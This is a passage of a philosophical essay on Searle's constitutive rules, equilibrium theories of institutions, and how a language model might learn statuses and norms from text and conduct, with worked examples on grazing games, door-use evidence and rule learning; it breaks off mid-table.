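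*In defence of constitutive rules* (Roversi, 2021) answers critics by arguing that a rule is constitutive because of how people use it, whatever its form. "Broken bottles count as weapons in pub brawls" has Searle's form, but its purpose is to bring bottles under existing rules. Roversi also argues that people respond to statuses in ways that go beyond the listed rules. In his example, a student who has failed a philosophy exam asks his professor for a week or two of personal tuition. The professor answers that he has already done everything the university requires. The student replies, "But you are a professor!", and the professor spends the rest of the day wondering whether he should do more.

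The example is convincing as an account of how people think, but weaker as proof that constitutive rules are a distinct kind, because a critic could say that the student is appealing to the purpose of the ordinary rules about teaching. Either way, someone who had memorised every regulation on professors could still fail to see why the student has grounds to complain. If how a rule is used matters more than its form, searching a text for "counts as" is a poor way to find constitutive rules, because it would find the broken bottles example and miss Hindriks's example of the landowners.

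### Money and companies without a physical X

Most money is not paper or metal. In his 1995 book, Searle suggested that a blip on a computer disk could be the X that counts as money. In an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith objected that the blip only represents the money and can't itself be used to buy anything. Debts have the same problem, since an IOU records a debt without being one, and many debts have no paper. Similarly, the border of Colorado is a mathematical line, and nothing on the ground has to count as the border.

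Smith's hardest case is an imaginary Dutch painting. A family in Genoa acquires it in Amsterdam, and about 90 years later someone finds it in their cellar. After a ten-year investigation, the family obtains documents confirming that they own it. If they own it now, they also owned it during the decades when no document recorded their ownership.

Searle replied that the formula was only a "useful mnemonic" for the idea that some things have functions because people treat them as having a status. He had never meant that the X must last as long as the Y. If he makes a promise on Tuesday, the sound of his voice is soon gone, but the obligation is still there on Thursday. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he went further and accepted that people can create a corporation without turning any existing object into one. They declare that it exists, and its existence gives other people statuses,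 such as shareholder or company officer.

Hindriks thinks this concedes too much. He proposes that people make up a corporation roughly as marble makes up a statue. A corporation can outlive all its present members, which shows that it is not identical to them, but does not show that it can exist without any people. His proposal is more plausible for a company with thousands of staff than for a shell company whose only trace is an entry in a register, though even a shell company has an owner.

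The debate matters in practice because it determines what kind of thing a record is. According to Searle, a change in someone's bank balance consists entirely in a change to the bank's representation of it. Smith (2012), in *How to Do Things with Documents*, argues more generally that many social entities exist because paper or digital documents support them. A record of such a status helps constitute it as well as providing evidence of it. A model that had studied the club's habits might estimate its balance at £8,050, but if the bank's record correctly stands at £8,000, the club has £8,000.

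### Ignorance and mistakes

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, defends a limited version of the idea that people cannot be wrong about statuses that depend on recognition. She argues that because institutions depend on our beliefs, we are protected from certain kinds of ignorance and error about them. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) calls it a widespread assumption that collective attitudes fix who or what belongs to a social kind, and so make such kinds transparent to us.

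But people are sometimes mistaken about particular cases. Smith imagines a man who murders a homeowner, hides her body and alters the property register, so that everybody believes he owns the house. Smith says the man counts as the owner but isn't. Likewise, Albanians who accept a forger's fake dollars are treating worthless paper as money.

Searle replies that a mistake of this kind presupposes an accepted standard. Calling the dollars fake means that they fail the criteria people prefer for counting something as a dollar, and those criteria override what happens in a particular shop. This seems right, and it shows that recognition matters most for the general rule. People have to accept the rule, but they can then be wrong about which things satisfy it.

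Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, allows for this by sorting social kinds by the attitudes they require. A recession can happen even if nobody has the concept of a recession. Money requires attitudes towards money, but not towards each note, so a banknote that slipped behind a cabinet before anyone saw it could still be money. Other kinds also require attitudes towards their individual instances. Sally's position among her friends seems to be of this last kind, because it is hard to see how she could be the boss if none of them had ever treated her as the boss.

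People can also be unaware of the general rule. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, considers a deliberately simple theory on which everyone in a community agrees to the rules of property. No such agreement was ever made, and most people could not state its terms. Even if their ancestors had made one, a forgotten agreement might bind nobody today. Searle required much less than unanimous agreement, but his account also faces the problem about terms, since few people who spend banknotes could say what makes one genuine. Hindriks suggests in passing that the relevant institutions accept the detailed rule and the public accepts the authority of those institutions.

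That still leaves disputes over which authority prevails. Smith cites houses in the former East Germany with three sets of claimants. One person had bought the house from the East German government, another had bought it from the Nazi government before fleeing to the West, and a Jewish family had left it behind when they escaped in the 1930s. Each claim was valid under some set of rules. Smith asks whether the rules of reunified Germany, if they take priority, do so because they count as having priority in some still wider context. This regress probably has to end with an authority that people simply accept, such as a court whose rulings they follow.

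The murderer's house is the more troubling case for a model. A model trained on every document about the house would name the murderer as the owner, as would a careful historian, and both would be wrong. Ownership depends on what people accept, but how often they call someone the owner is only a statistical proxy for it.

### What a body of text could teach

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so applying their theories to models is an inference. If Searle is right, a large collection of text is an unusually good source on statuses. It contains statutes, minutes, deeds and treaties, which are often the words people used to create a status. It also contains the everyday talk that maintains statuses, such as a newsletter that mentions "our treasurer", and such talk is part of what makes someone a treasurer. The complaint that a language model has only words to learn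 from is therefore weaker for institutional facts than for brute facts, such as whether an animal is a tiger, which don't depend on what people say.

However, a description of a declaration does not have the declaration's effect. "The treasurer is hereby removed" could appear in genuine minutes, a novel, a template for club secretaries or a motion that the members rejected. The content *p* is the same in all four cases, but only the genuine minutes record a removal. To tell whether a removal is in force, a reader needs to know who produced the words, whether they had the power to remove the treasurer and whether anyone has since reversed the decision. The surrounding text does not always answer these questions.

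The council chatbot could report a parking permission but could not grant one. Similarly, a model that writes these words does not remove anyone unless the members have accepted a rule that its output counts as a removal.

How much the text leaves out depends partly on whether Searle was right that constitutive rules require language. His dog could learn to come when called, but he thought it could never vote, because a vote exists only if someone can represent it as a vote. Hindriks objects that this shows only that some kind of representation is needed, and thoughts could supply it without words. If Hindriks is right, a community could live for generations under rights that nobody had ever stated. Its members might write a lot about fences and harvests, and a model trained on their writing would have to infer the rights from that.

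Even in a highly literate society, people may not write down the rules that matter most. Searle observed that statuses tend to work best when nobody notices them. Newspapers refer to "the president" every day but rarely explain what makes someone president unless two people claim the office.

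## Institutions as equilibria and the attempt to unite the two theories

People often follow unwritten rules. According to the equilibrium theory of institutions, which comes mainly from game theory and economics, they do so because nobody can gain by being the only one to deviate. The theory needs no constitutive rules. If it is right, a treasurer's authority consists of a pattern of conduct and expectations, and a model that learned the whole pattern would have learned the authority.

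### Conventions

The American philosopher David Lewis laid the foundations of the equilibrium account in his 1969 book *Convention*. Drivers don't much mind which side of the road they use, as long as they all use the same one. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria, and which one a country has usually depends on its history. If everyone has kept left so far, each driver expects the others to continue, and so has a reason to keep left too.

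For Lewis, a regularity is a convention if people conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do, although a different regularity would have served them about as well. All this must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nobody needs to have agreed to the convention or stated it.

### The grazing game

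Hindriks, who had argued that statuses are more than a way of talking, later worked with the philosopher Francesco Guala to unite this theory with Searle's. Guala and Hindriks, in *A Unified Social Ontology*, tell a fable about the origin of property. The Nuer graze their cattle north of a river and the Dinka graze theirs to the south. When the river dries up, either tribe can graze anywhere, and for each piece of land both have to decide whether to use it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the Nuer:

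| | Dinka graze | Dinka stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuer graze** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Nuer stay away** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both graze, they fight and get nothing. A tribe that stays away gets 1 whatever the other does. There are two equilibria in which one tribe grazes and the other stays away, but nothing in the game determines which tribe should graze.

Suppose each tribe tosses its own coin and grazes if it lands heads. The four outcomes are equally likely, so each tribe expects (0 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1. This is also an equilibrium, because grazing and staying away both yield an average of 1 against an opponent who grazes half the time. But either tribe could get 1 for certain by never grazing the disputed land.

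Suppose someone tosses a coin in public and announces "the Nuer graze" for heads or "the Dinka graze" for tails. Each tribe gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5. Neither gains by disobeying. A tribe told to stay away would get 0 instead of 1 if it grazed, and a tribe told to graze would get 1 instead of 2 if it stayed away. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in the 1970s. The players base their actions on a shared signal, and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it.

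The tribes can coordinate by the dry riverbed instead of the coin. If a disputed plot is equally likely to lie on either side, and the Nuer graze only to the north and the Dinka only to the south, each tribe again averages 1.5. A tribe that grazed everywhere while its neighbour respected the border would average only 1. The riverbed works as a border because both tribes base their decisions on it, even though it cannot physically stop cattle. Peter Vanderschraaf showed that Lewis's conventions are also correlated equilibria, with past behaviour as the signal.

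The treasurer's authority can be described in the same way. The members' vote is a public signal, and the bank, the suppliers and the members all act on it. Until noon they treat her signature as the club's, and from then on they treat her successor's as the club's. On this view, her authority lay in how other people were disposed to respond to her signature, not in the payments she made.

### Rules that nobody follows and equilibria without rules

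In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, the philosophers Hindriks and Guala argue that neither rules nor equilibria are enough on their own to explain institutions. They give the example of a French ban on women wearing trousers, which dated from 1799 and was still formally in place in 2010, although nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. They also discuss American highways where the official speed limit is 65 miles per hour but many people drive at up to 75. If the police overlook small violations and fine large ones, drivers have a reason to stay below about 75 and the police have little reason to become stricter. A list of official rules would not explain why people respect the higher limit and ignore the lower one.

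Defining institutions only as equilibria includes too much. When a male speckled wood butterfly flies into a patch of sunlight that another male already occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. This is a correlated equilibrium, with prior occupation as the signal, but butterflies do not own patches of sunlight. Hindriks and Guala argue that the butterflies are limited to this one signal, whereas people can represent strategies in symbols, think of alternatives and adopt them. They conclude that institutions are *rules in equilibrium*, meaning rules that people can represent and have an incentive to follow.

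### Deriving the constitutive rule

If institutions are rules in equilibrium, the rules involved so far are regulative ones. Guala and Hindriks argue that Searle's constitutive rules add nothing of substance to them:

1. The tribes' convention is a pair of strategies. The Nuer graze land north of the riverbed and leave land to the south alone, and the Dinka do the reverse.
2. Each strategy has the form "if X, do Y", so it is a regulative rule. An outside observer sees an equilibrium, while the players see rules to follow.
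3. Anyone can introduce a new term with the two rules of Hindriks's status account. The first, which the two philosophers now call a *base rule*, is "If land lies north of the river, it is Nuer property." The status rule is "If land is Nuer property, only the Nuer graze it."
4. The term is dispensable. Without it, the two sentences combine into "if land lies north of the river, only the Nuer graze it". Using the term does not allow any new conclusion about who grazes where.
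5. The base rule and the status rule together make up what Searle calls a constitutive rule. His formula "X counts as Y" means little until someone says what Y involves.
6. A constitutive rule is therefore a set of regulative rules with a name attached, and the institution can exist before anyone names it.

This also gives language a smaller role than Searle gave it. In another version of the fable there is no river, and the elders publicly declare where each tribe will graze. Searle would say the declaration creates the border, whereas Guala and Hindriks say it makes one equilibrium stand out from the others, as a public coin toss could have done.

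The derivation has a gap between steps 1 and 4. The original strategy requires the Nuer to graze in the north, but the final sentence requires only that nobody else graze there. A Nuer herder who left the grass to grow would violate the strategy but not the final sentence. The derivation replaces an instruction to use the land with a restriction on other people's use of it. That restriction is much closer to property, but it did not come from the game.

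Guala and Hindriks accept that land can belong to the Nuer even if they never graze it. To allow for this, they add a permission for the Nuer and a prohibition for the Dinka, and treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition. This is von Wright's weak permission, which does not distinguish the treasurer's £500 allowance from her freedom to pay in cryptocurrency.

### Where do the rights come from?

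In his 2015 reply to Hindriks and Guala, Searle pointed out that an owner is not under orders to do anything, so a pair of instructions to use or not use land could not describe even very simple property. Hindriks and Guala had summarised their strategies as the rule that whoever first occupies land "has the right to its exclusive use". Searle objected that the strategies mention only using the land and leaving it alone, which does not account for the word "right". He concluded that Hindriks and Guala had assumed what they were supposed to explain.

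An equilibrium theorist could answer the point about instructions by describing how other people respond. Nobody minds if a Nuer herder leaves a northern plot ungrazed, but there is a fight if a Dinka herder grazes it. From these responses, the theorist could distinguish something the Nuer may do from something the Dinka must not do, without using the word "right".

Searle's argument about promises is harder to answer. He agreed that he drove on the right only because everyone else did. But for all he knew, most people break most of their promises, and he thought this had no bearing on whether he had to keep his own. The institution would disappear if everybody always broke their promises, but short of that, the obligation comes from making the promise, not from what other people do.

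Guala and Hindriks, following the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, represent the force of a norm as an amount, δ, subtracted from the payoff for breaking it. Suppose two gardeners share a water tank. If both hold back, each gets 2, and if both take all they can, each gets 1. If only one holds back, that gardener gets 0 and the other gets 3. Taking all you can gives you a higher payoff whatever your neighbour does, and no shared signal can change that. But suppose a fine, a quarrel or a bad conscience lowers your payoff by 3 if you take all you can while your neighbour holds back. You then get 0 instead of 3, so holding back is the best response to a neighbour who holds back, and the norm has created a new equilibrium.

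Guala (2015), in *The Normativity of Institutions*, argues that a theory of institutions should describe what norms do and leave the question of what they are to other fields. In his view, normativity is not essential to institutions and has no single source. "You ought to slow down" might mean that otherwise you will be fined, I will be angry, you will feel guilty if you cause an accident, or God will punish you. He thinks it would be a mistake to build a general theory on any one of these.

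His main example is apartheid. Nelson Mandela recalled that the black lawyers at the law firm where he worked were expected not to use the same teacups as the white staff. Black South Africans mostly obeyed such rules because they feared punishment, and it would be bizarre to say they had jointly agreed to them.

The example refutes the view that institutions rest on a collective agreement or a shared commitment, but by then Searle had replaced acceptance with the weaker notion of recognition. It doesn't establish that normativity is inessential, because Guala says that the rules "carried deontic force". His case for neutrality is stronger. An economist studying traffic may only need to know how strongly an obligation influences drivers, not what an obligation is.

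However, anyone who wants to know whether a model has represented an obligation needs to distinguish an obligation from a cost. If a gang threatens the treasurer, refusing to pay becomes very costly, but the club does not owe the gang any money. Hart made much the same objection to theories that reduce law to threats.

### Hindriks's later theory

Hindriks later moved away from the idea that a norm is just a cost. *Institutions and their strength* (Hindriks 2021) says that a social norm exists in a group if a substantial number of its members expect others to believe that people ought to act in a certain way. They need not believe it themselves. Someone may think it silly to greet acquaintances in the supermarket and still know that he is supposed to. The norm would exist even if everyone thought it silly but wrongly assumed that the others took it seriously.

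On this account, an institution is a social norm that governs a practice. To govern it, the norm has to give enough people some extra motivation to comply, even if too little to change what they do. A ban on littering can therefore be an institution even in a city full of litter. A stable pattern without a norm is only a "social practice", so Hindriks, unlike Guala, now makes normativity essential to institutions.

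Hindriks also proposes a way to measure an institution's strength. Suppose cheating in an exam is worth 20 to a student and honesty is worth 10, so a norm against cheating needs a weight of just over 10 to make honesty the better choice. At one university, expected sanctions contribute 4 and students' respect for the honour code contributes 2. The code's strength is about 6/10 = 0.6, and cheating is widespread. At another, sanctions also contribute 4 but respect contributes 8, so the strength is about 12/10 = 1.2, and students mostly comply.

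Someone who knew only the sanctions could not tell these universities apart. Judging only by how often students cheated, they might think the first had no honour code. The numbers are invented, and respect for a rule is hard to measure, but the example shows that the conduct, the sanctions and the norm can vary separately.

### How a community comes to punish the same things

Sanctions help to sustain a norm only if people are willing to impose them and agree on which acts deserve them. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model a community without police or courts that can use force. A seller deals separately with two buyers and can cut costs in ways that might cheat them. Each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating. A boycott deters the seller only if both buyers take part, even though joining a boycott over someone else's complaint is costly and brings no immediate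 benefit.

In the model, a buyer joins in punishing the seller to signal to the others that she still considers the arrangement worth keeping. If she stays out, everyone infers that joint punishment has broken down, and the seller no longer has a reason to treat her fairly either. The buyers also need a public way to classify the seller's acts as wrongful or not, such as the rulings of village elders or a merchant guild. The body that issues these rulings needs no force of its own, because the buyers carry out the punishment.

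Hadfield and Weingast found that such a body can sustain the equilibrium only if its classifications are general, stable, impersonal and open to the concerns of people whose cases it has not yet considered. If a guild always favoured the same merchant, for example, the others would have little reason to join its boycotts. Legal philosophers have long listed similar qualities as features of the rule of law, but Hadfield and Weingast derive them from what keeps people willing to punish. Their later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), describes the rule of law as an equilibrium among institutions, beliefs and behaviour, which cannot be found in any one of them alone.

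A ruling by the elders therefore coordinates people's behaviour, as the riverbed does in the grazing game. Searle would say that it counts as a verdict because people recognise the elders' authority. For Hadfield and Weingast, the elders have authority as long as people base their punishments on what the elders say. However, their model classifies acts only as punishable or not, so it cannot express that a treasurer's signature on a £600 claim is void but not forbidden.

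### Why communities keep silly rules

Many rules forbid things that harm nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule *important* if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and *silly* if it does not. A speed limit is important and a dress code is silly, though people who follow a silly rule may care about it deeply.

One example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. A machine that watched the Awá and copied only the steps that help an arrow fly would make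 good arrows but break the Awá's rules.

The researchers explain the value of such rules with a simulation of groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one agent is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is the kind of agent who punishes violations and breaks it otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. If a fraction θ of the group are punishers, a victim's expected payoff is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group punishes, even before subtracting the payoff lost by signalling that one is a punisher. The agents don't know θ at the start and learn about it by watching.

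Silly rules give people more chances to see whether others punish violations, without putting a victim at risk. Suppose 80% of a group are punishers and a newcomer starts out thinking every value of θ, the share of punishers, is equally likely. After seeing four punishers in five interactions, she would estimate θ at (1 + 4) / (2 + 5), or 71%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. After seeing 40 in 50, she would estimate it at 79%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

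In the simulations, when signaling a willingness to punish reduced members' payoffs only slightly, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up faster when enforcement really had fallen too low for membership to be worthwhile, which the authors count as an advantage because members could leave a bad arrangement sooner. When the loss from signaling was 0.02 per interaction, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

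These results show how pointless rules could help a group survive, not that the Awá or anyone else have them for that reason. But they do give a learner a reason not to treat everything beyond a practice's apparent purpose as noise.

### What each theory implies for learning

If a status is a rule in equilibrium, we can learn everything about the treasurer's authority from data on what people do, what they expect of one another and how they would respond to every departure from the rule. Some tests of AI systems already take this approach. *NormGym* (2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, and *Reading the Room* (2026) tests models on silly norms because such norms are unlikely to appear in the training data.

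Hadfield and Weingast's version also implies that a learner should find out whose classifications people follow, such as the committee's, and then check from people's behaviour whether they still follow them. Under this theory, a rulebook is useful evidence only while people act on it.

Even so, the records may contain very little of what the theory requires, because an equilibrium includes what people would do in situations that never arise. When a norm works perfectly, the records may contain no punishments to learn from. This happens in the silly-rules simulation, where nobody is ever punished because outsiders can see who would punish them and behave accordingly.

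If Searle is right, conduct and sanctions are only evidence of a status, and they can mislead, because people sometimes punish acts that break no rule and overlook acts that do. A learner would also need the declarations that created the status and the rules about who could make them. For example, if a highway's legal limit is 65 but police rarely fine anyone driving below 75, a model trained only on traffic and fines would put the limit at about 75. That would help a driver predict whether they will get a ticket, but they would need a model trained on the traffic code to learn whether driving at 70 is legal.

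### An obligation that everyone breaks

An obligation that everyone breaks and nobody enforces puts more pressure on both theories. Suppose the gardening club once voted for a rule that members must write down how much water they take. Nobody ever has, and nobody has ever complained. Whether they have an obligation may depend on what the members think. Searle did not discuss such a case, so the last column is an inference from what he wrote about promises and recognition:

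| What the members think | Theory based on conduct and sanctions alone | Hindriks's later theory | Searle's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody remembers the rule | No obligation | No social norm | An obligation, if members still accept that the club's rules bind them until repealed |
| Each member thinks the others take the rule seriously | No obligation | A social norm, and a weak institution if it motivates enough people | An obligation |
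| Everyone knows that nobody takes the rule seriously | No obligation | No social norm | Unclear, because the members may have stopped recognising the rule or only stopped following it |

The water meter readings are the same in all three cases, and none involves sanctions, so a learner with only this evidence could not tell them apart. The theory in the second column treats them alike, which is reasonable if everyone has forgotten the rule but seems wrong if members feel slightly guilty every time they fill a watering can.

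Most equilibrium theorists would also count the members' expectations, which distinguish a rule people take seriously from one they don't. People often express these expectations in writing. An email in which a member writes "I know we're supposed to write it down" is better evidence of the norm than years of meter readings, so a model trained on the club's correspondence might detect an obligation that has never affected anyone's behaviour. Hindriks's theory explains why this evidence matters, and it seems the best of the three for social norms.

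It is less convincing for formal rules. Suppose the new treasurer finds the old rulebook in a dry summer and asks for the water records. The members may protest that nobody has kept any for 30 years, but that would not settle whether the rule still binds them. In Scots law, some very old statutes can lapse through long disuse, whereas in English law a statute stays in force until Parliament repeals it. The club could have adopted either principle, and 30 years of ignoring the rule would look the same under both.

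An equilibrium theorist can reply that the answer depends on what the members and the committee would do once the rulebook was found. That may be true, but until then a learner can't work out the answer from the club's conduct.

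## Whether conduct can fix what is permitted

The gardening club's water meter gives the same readings whether its members have forgotten the rule about recording water or feel guilty each time they break it. A sceptic could generalise from such cases to an argument that no model trained on data can learn what is permitted:

1. Different norms can lead to the same conduct.
2. A model trained on data has only conduct to learn from.
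3. No reasonable assumption made in advance tells the model which of those norms is in force.

If all three premises are true, a model could observe a community forever without learning what its members are permitted to do. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The premise about different norms is largely right. The other two are too strong, but part of the argument holds without them.

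### Different norms with the same conduct

An unused permission can look like a ban. If a club lets members bring guests on Sundays and nobody ever does, its visitors' book will match that of a club that bans guests. A rule that everyone breaks can look like no rule, as when dogs are required to be on a lead but owners always let them run loose.

A habit that nobody enforces can also look like a duty. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do expect others to queue for coffee. Someone who only counted how often people did each might think both were compulsory. Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by watching, because complying with one usually involves no visible action. Even a complete record of a day at the beach would not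 show whether something nobody did was forbidden or just unappealing.

### Two doors

The problem is easier to see with numbers. In this invented example, a village hall has two entrances, A and B, and 99% of visitors use A. One hypothesis is that the hall forbids visitors to use B and 99% of them comply. The other is that visitors may use either door and 99% prefer A because it is nearer the car park. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between the hypotheses as follows:

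new odds of a ban = old odds × P(evidence | ban) / P(evidence | no ban)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. It is 0.99/0.99 = 1 for a visitor who uses A and 0.01/0.01 = 1 for a visitor who uses B. A learner who starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of a ban will therefore still have those odds after observing any number of visitors.

Then a woman comes in through B and the caretaker tells her off. Suppose a visitor who uses B gets a rebuke half the time if there is a ban, and 1% of the time if there isn't, since some caretakers are irritable. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the odds of a ban rise from 1:4 to 50:4, a probability of about 93%.

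The lack of a rebuke is informative too. Each time someone uses B and nobody objects, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.99, so the odds of a ban roughly halve. If ten visitors used B and nobody objected, the evidence would favour "no ban" by more than 900 to 1.

Conduct alone can sometimes separate the hypotheses if circumstances change. Suppose scaffolding goes up around A, and visitors have to climb over it. If they merely preferred A, most of them will switch to B. If B is forbidden, more of them will climb or go home. But circumstances that reveal the difference may never arise, and for some norms it is hard to think of any. For example, a ban that everybody has forgotten would not affect what visitors do, with or without the scaffolding.

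Rebukes have a similar limitation, because the ratio of 50 depends on the assumption that people enforce bans. If the hall forbids visitors to use B but the caretaker never enforces this, rebukes are equally rare under both hypotheses and the ratio is 1 again. The caretaker's words also matter. "You're letting the cold in" may only be a complaint about the draught, but "Can't you read the sign?" is good evidence of a rule.

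### Evidence other than conduct

A rebuke is evidence of how other people regard an act, so a learner who can observe rebukes has more than the act itself to go on. Malle and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms, each with its own gaps:

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sign, or an order from a parent | It is rare, and it leaves out much of the context |
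| Patterns of behaviour | Everyone in a cafeteria clears their own dishes | Shared desires can produce the same pattern |
| Consequences | People queue although they would rather get their ice cream at once | The learner has to know what people want |
| Approval and disapproval | Someone scolds a queue-jumper | Disapproval is rarer where most people comply, and nobody gets praise for queueing |

On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only queueing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways. A better clue is that people who wait are giving up something they want. When people do that regularly, a norm may be the reason.

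Some learning methods ignore these clues. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system infers people's goals from what they do. Malle and colleagues object that, without additions, this approach cannot distinguish norms that apply to some people from those that apply to everyone. A system that learned from how students behave in a classroom would classify the teacher as breaking the rules. They conclude that observation alone would not produce a machine that understood norms, and recommend giving robots a starting set of norms to revise through experience.

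They had in mind a robot that learns mostly by watching people. A language model learns from text, which contains much more of the other evidence, including statutes, club minutes, advice columns, complaints and court judgments. Text also contains excuses. Someone who writes "Sorry I came in through B, but the scaffolding was in the way" reveals that there is a rule and suggests one of its exceptions. Excuses are particularly useful because they can reveal a rule even when nobody has punished the person who broke it. The claim that a model trained on data has only conduct to learn from is therefore false of language models, whatever use they make of the other evidence.

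Text also has gaps, and prohibitions may again be the harder case. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library or a beach. Given a minute per picture, some listed what one is supposed to do there and others listed what one is not allowed to do. On average, people listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place, and they agreed less about the prohibitions. In a second study, 100 people judged whether particular norms applied to a scene, and they were slower and less consistent about prohibitions. If people write about the norms that come readily to mind, their writing probably under-represents prohibitions.

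### Learning from what people say

Some researchers have built systems that learn norms from *testimony*, meaning statements such as "you should help others". *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a system that distinguishes what people normally do from what they should do. The slides for the talk, *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, express this as OBL(*x*) ↛ happens(*x*), meaning that an obligation to do something does not imply that people do it. "You should not cheat" states an *injunctive* norm, and "people often cheat" states a *descriptive* one. The system records how permissible an act is separately from how prevalent it is, so it can record cheating as both common and forbidden.

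Testimony is often ambiguous. If a member tells a newcomer "you don't have to write down your water", recording it is not obligatory, but could be optional or forbidden. Olson and Forbus handled this with Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing that weight among them.

Suppose the newcomer gives this statement a weight of 0.8. That leaves 0.2 for the possibility that it provides no information. Another member, with the treasurer standing next to him, says "you must write it down", and the newcomer gives this a weight of only 0.5. To combine the statements, she multiplies the weights in each pair:

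| | "You must" (0.5) | No information (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **"You don't have to" (0.8)** | Contradiction: 0.40 | Not obligatory: 0.40 |
| **No information (0.2)** | Obligatory: 0.10 | Any status: 0.10 |

She then discards the contradiction and divides the other numbers by the remaining 0.60, which gives about 0.67 for "not obligatory", 0.17 for "obligatory" and 0.17 for ignorance. She could not have learned any of this from the water meter.

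The result depends on what the weights measure. Olson and Forbus's system based them on how morally trustworthy it rated each speaker. That makes sense for a machine meant to adopt good norms, but such a machine could not learn the norms of an immoral community, because it would rate nobody there as trustworthy. To find out what a community's norms are, it is better to base the weights on how likely each speaker is to be sincere and well informed.

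Testimony therefore helps with unused permissions and widely broken rules, since people can talk about both. But the newcomer could use it only because the possibilities she was considering already included "obligatory", "optional" and "forbidden". Someone who took "you must write it down" as a prediction would have formed a false belief about the members' habits without learning what their duties were.

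### How people choose between rules

Even explicit teaching leaves many possibilities open, because a few examples usually fit several rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that people choose between these rules using the *size principle*, which psychologists had already applied to word learning. If two rules fit the examples, the narrower one gains more support, because under the broader rule it would be a coincidence for all the examples to fit the narrower one too.

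A new gardener hears stories about members breaking a rule on plastic in the compost. The rule might forbid only putting plastic in, or it might also forbid seeing plastic there and leaving it. Suppose four kinds of incident break the narrow rule, and the broad rule covers those four plus four kinds of neglect. If each story is a random draw from the kinds of incident that break the rule, each kind of story about putting plastic in has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. After *n* such stories, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2ⁿ to 1, or 32 to 1 after five, so the gardener has evidence that neglect is not forbidden even though nobody has mentioned it.

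People can reach such conclusions from even fewer examples. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that in the earlier work, participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer that the rule did not also cover merely allowing it. In the compost example, one story favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so the size principle alone would not justify much confidence.

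One explanation is that people are born with a bias towards rules about what they do rather than what they allow. Ayars and Nichols proposed instead that people learn the bias, because most of the rules they come across are of this kind. They called the result an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what sort of rule to expect.

If this account is right, the premise that no reasonable assumption can close the gap is weaker than it looks, because an expectation based on many earlier rules seems reasonable. But such an expectation can't explain how people learned their first rule, since they must have been able to recognise something as a rule before generalising about rules.

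The same kind of inference can help a learner work out whom a rule applies to. Experiments and computational analyses by Partington, Nichols and Kushnir suggest that people can learn rules restricted to one group through ordinary statistical inference, without any built-in tribal bias. If staff and visitors both use door B, but the dozen people the caretaker rebukes for using it are all visitors, then "visitors may not use B" becomes more likely than "nobody may use B". A learner who reasoned this way in the classroom would not conclude that the teacher was breaking the students' rules.

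However, the size principle only works if the examples are selected in the right way. If members tell stories about people putting plastic in the compost because those stories are funnier, the lack of stories about neglect means very little. It may also mean little in a large collection of text, because writers tend to mention what is surprising or scandalous.

### What people infer from silence

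As von Wright argued, logic alone cannot settle whether an act that a rulebook doesn't mention is permitted or forbidden. People often work it out from the kinds of rules the book contains. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) found that people who learned prohibitions tended to infer that whatever is not forbidden is permitted (*natural liberty*), while people who learned permissions tended to infer that whatever is not permitted is forbidden (*residual prohibition*).

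Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated this kind of experiment and added obligations. They told 120 adults about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns and a rulebook for mice that contained only two rules. One group of 40 read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, another that mice must not visit them, and another that mice must visit them. All of them then rated the status of a visit to the green barn by a mouse called Marky, on scales from 1 to 6:

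| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permitted | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
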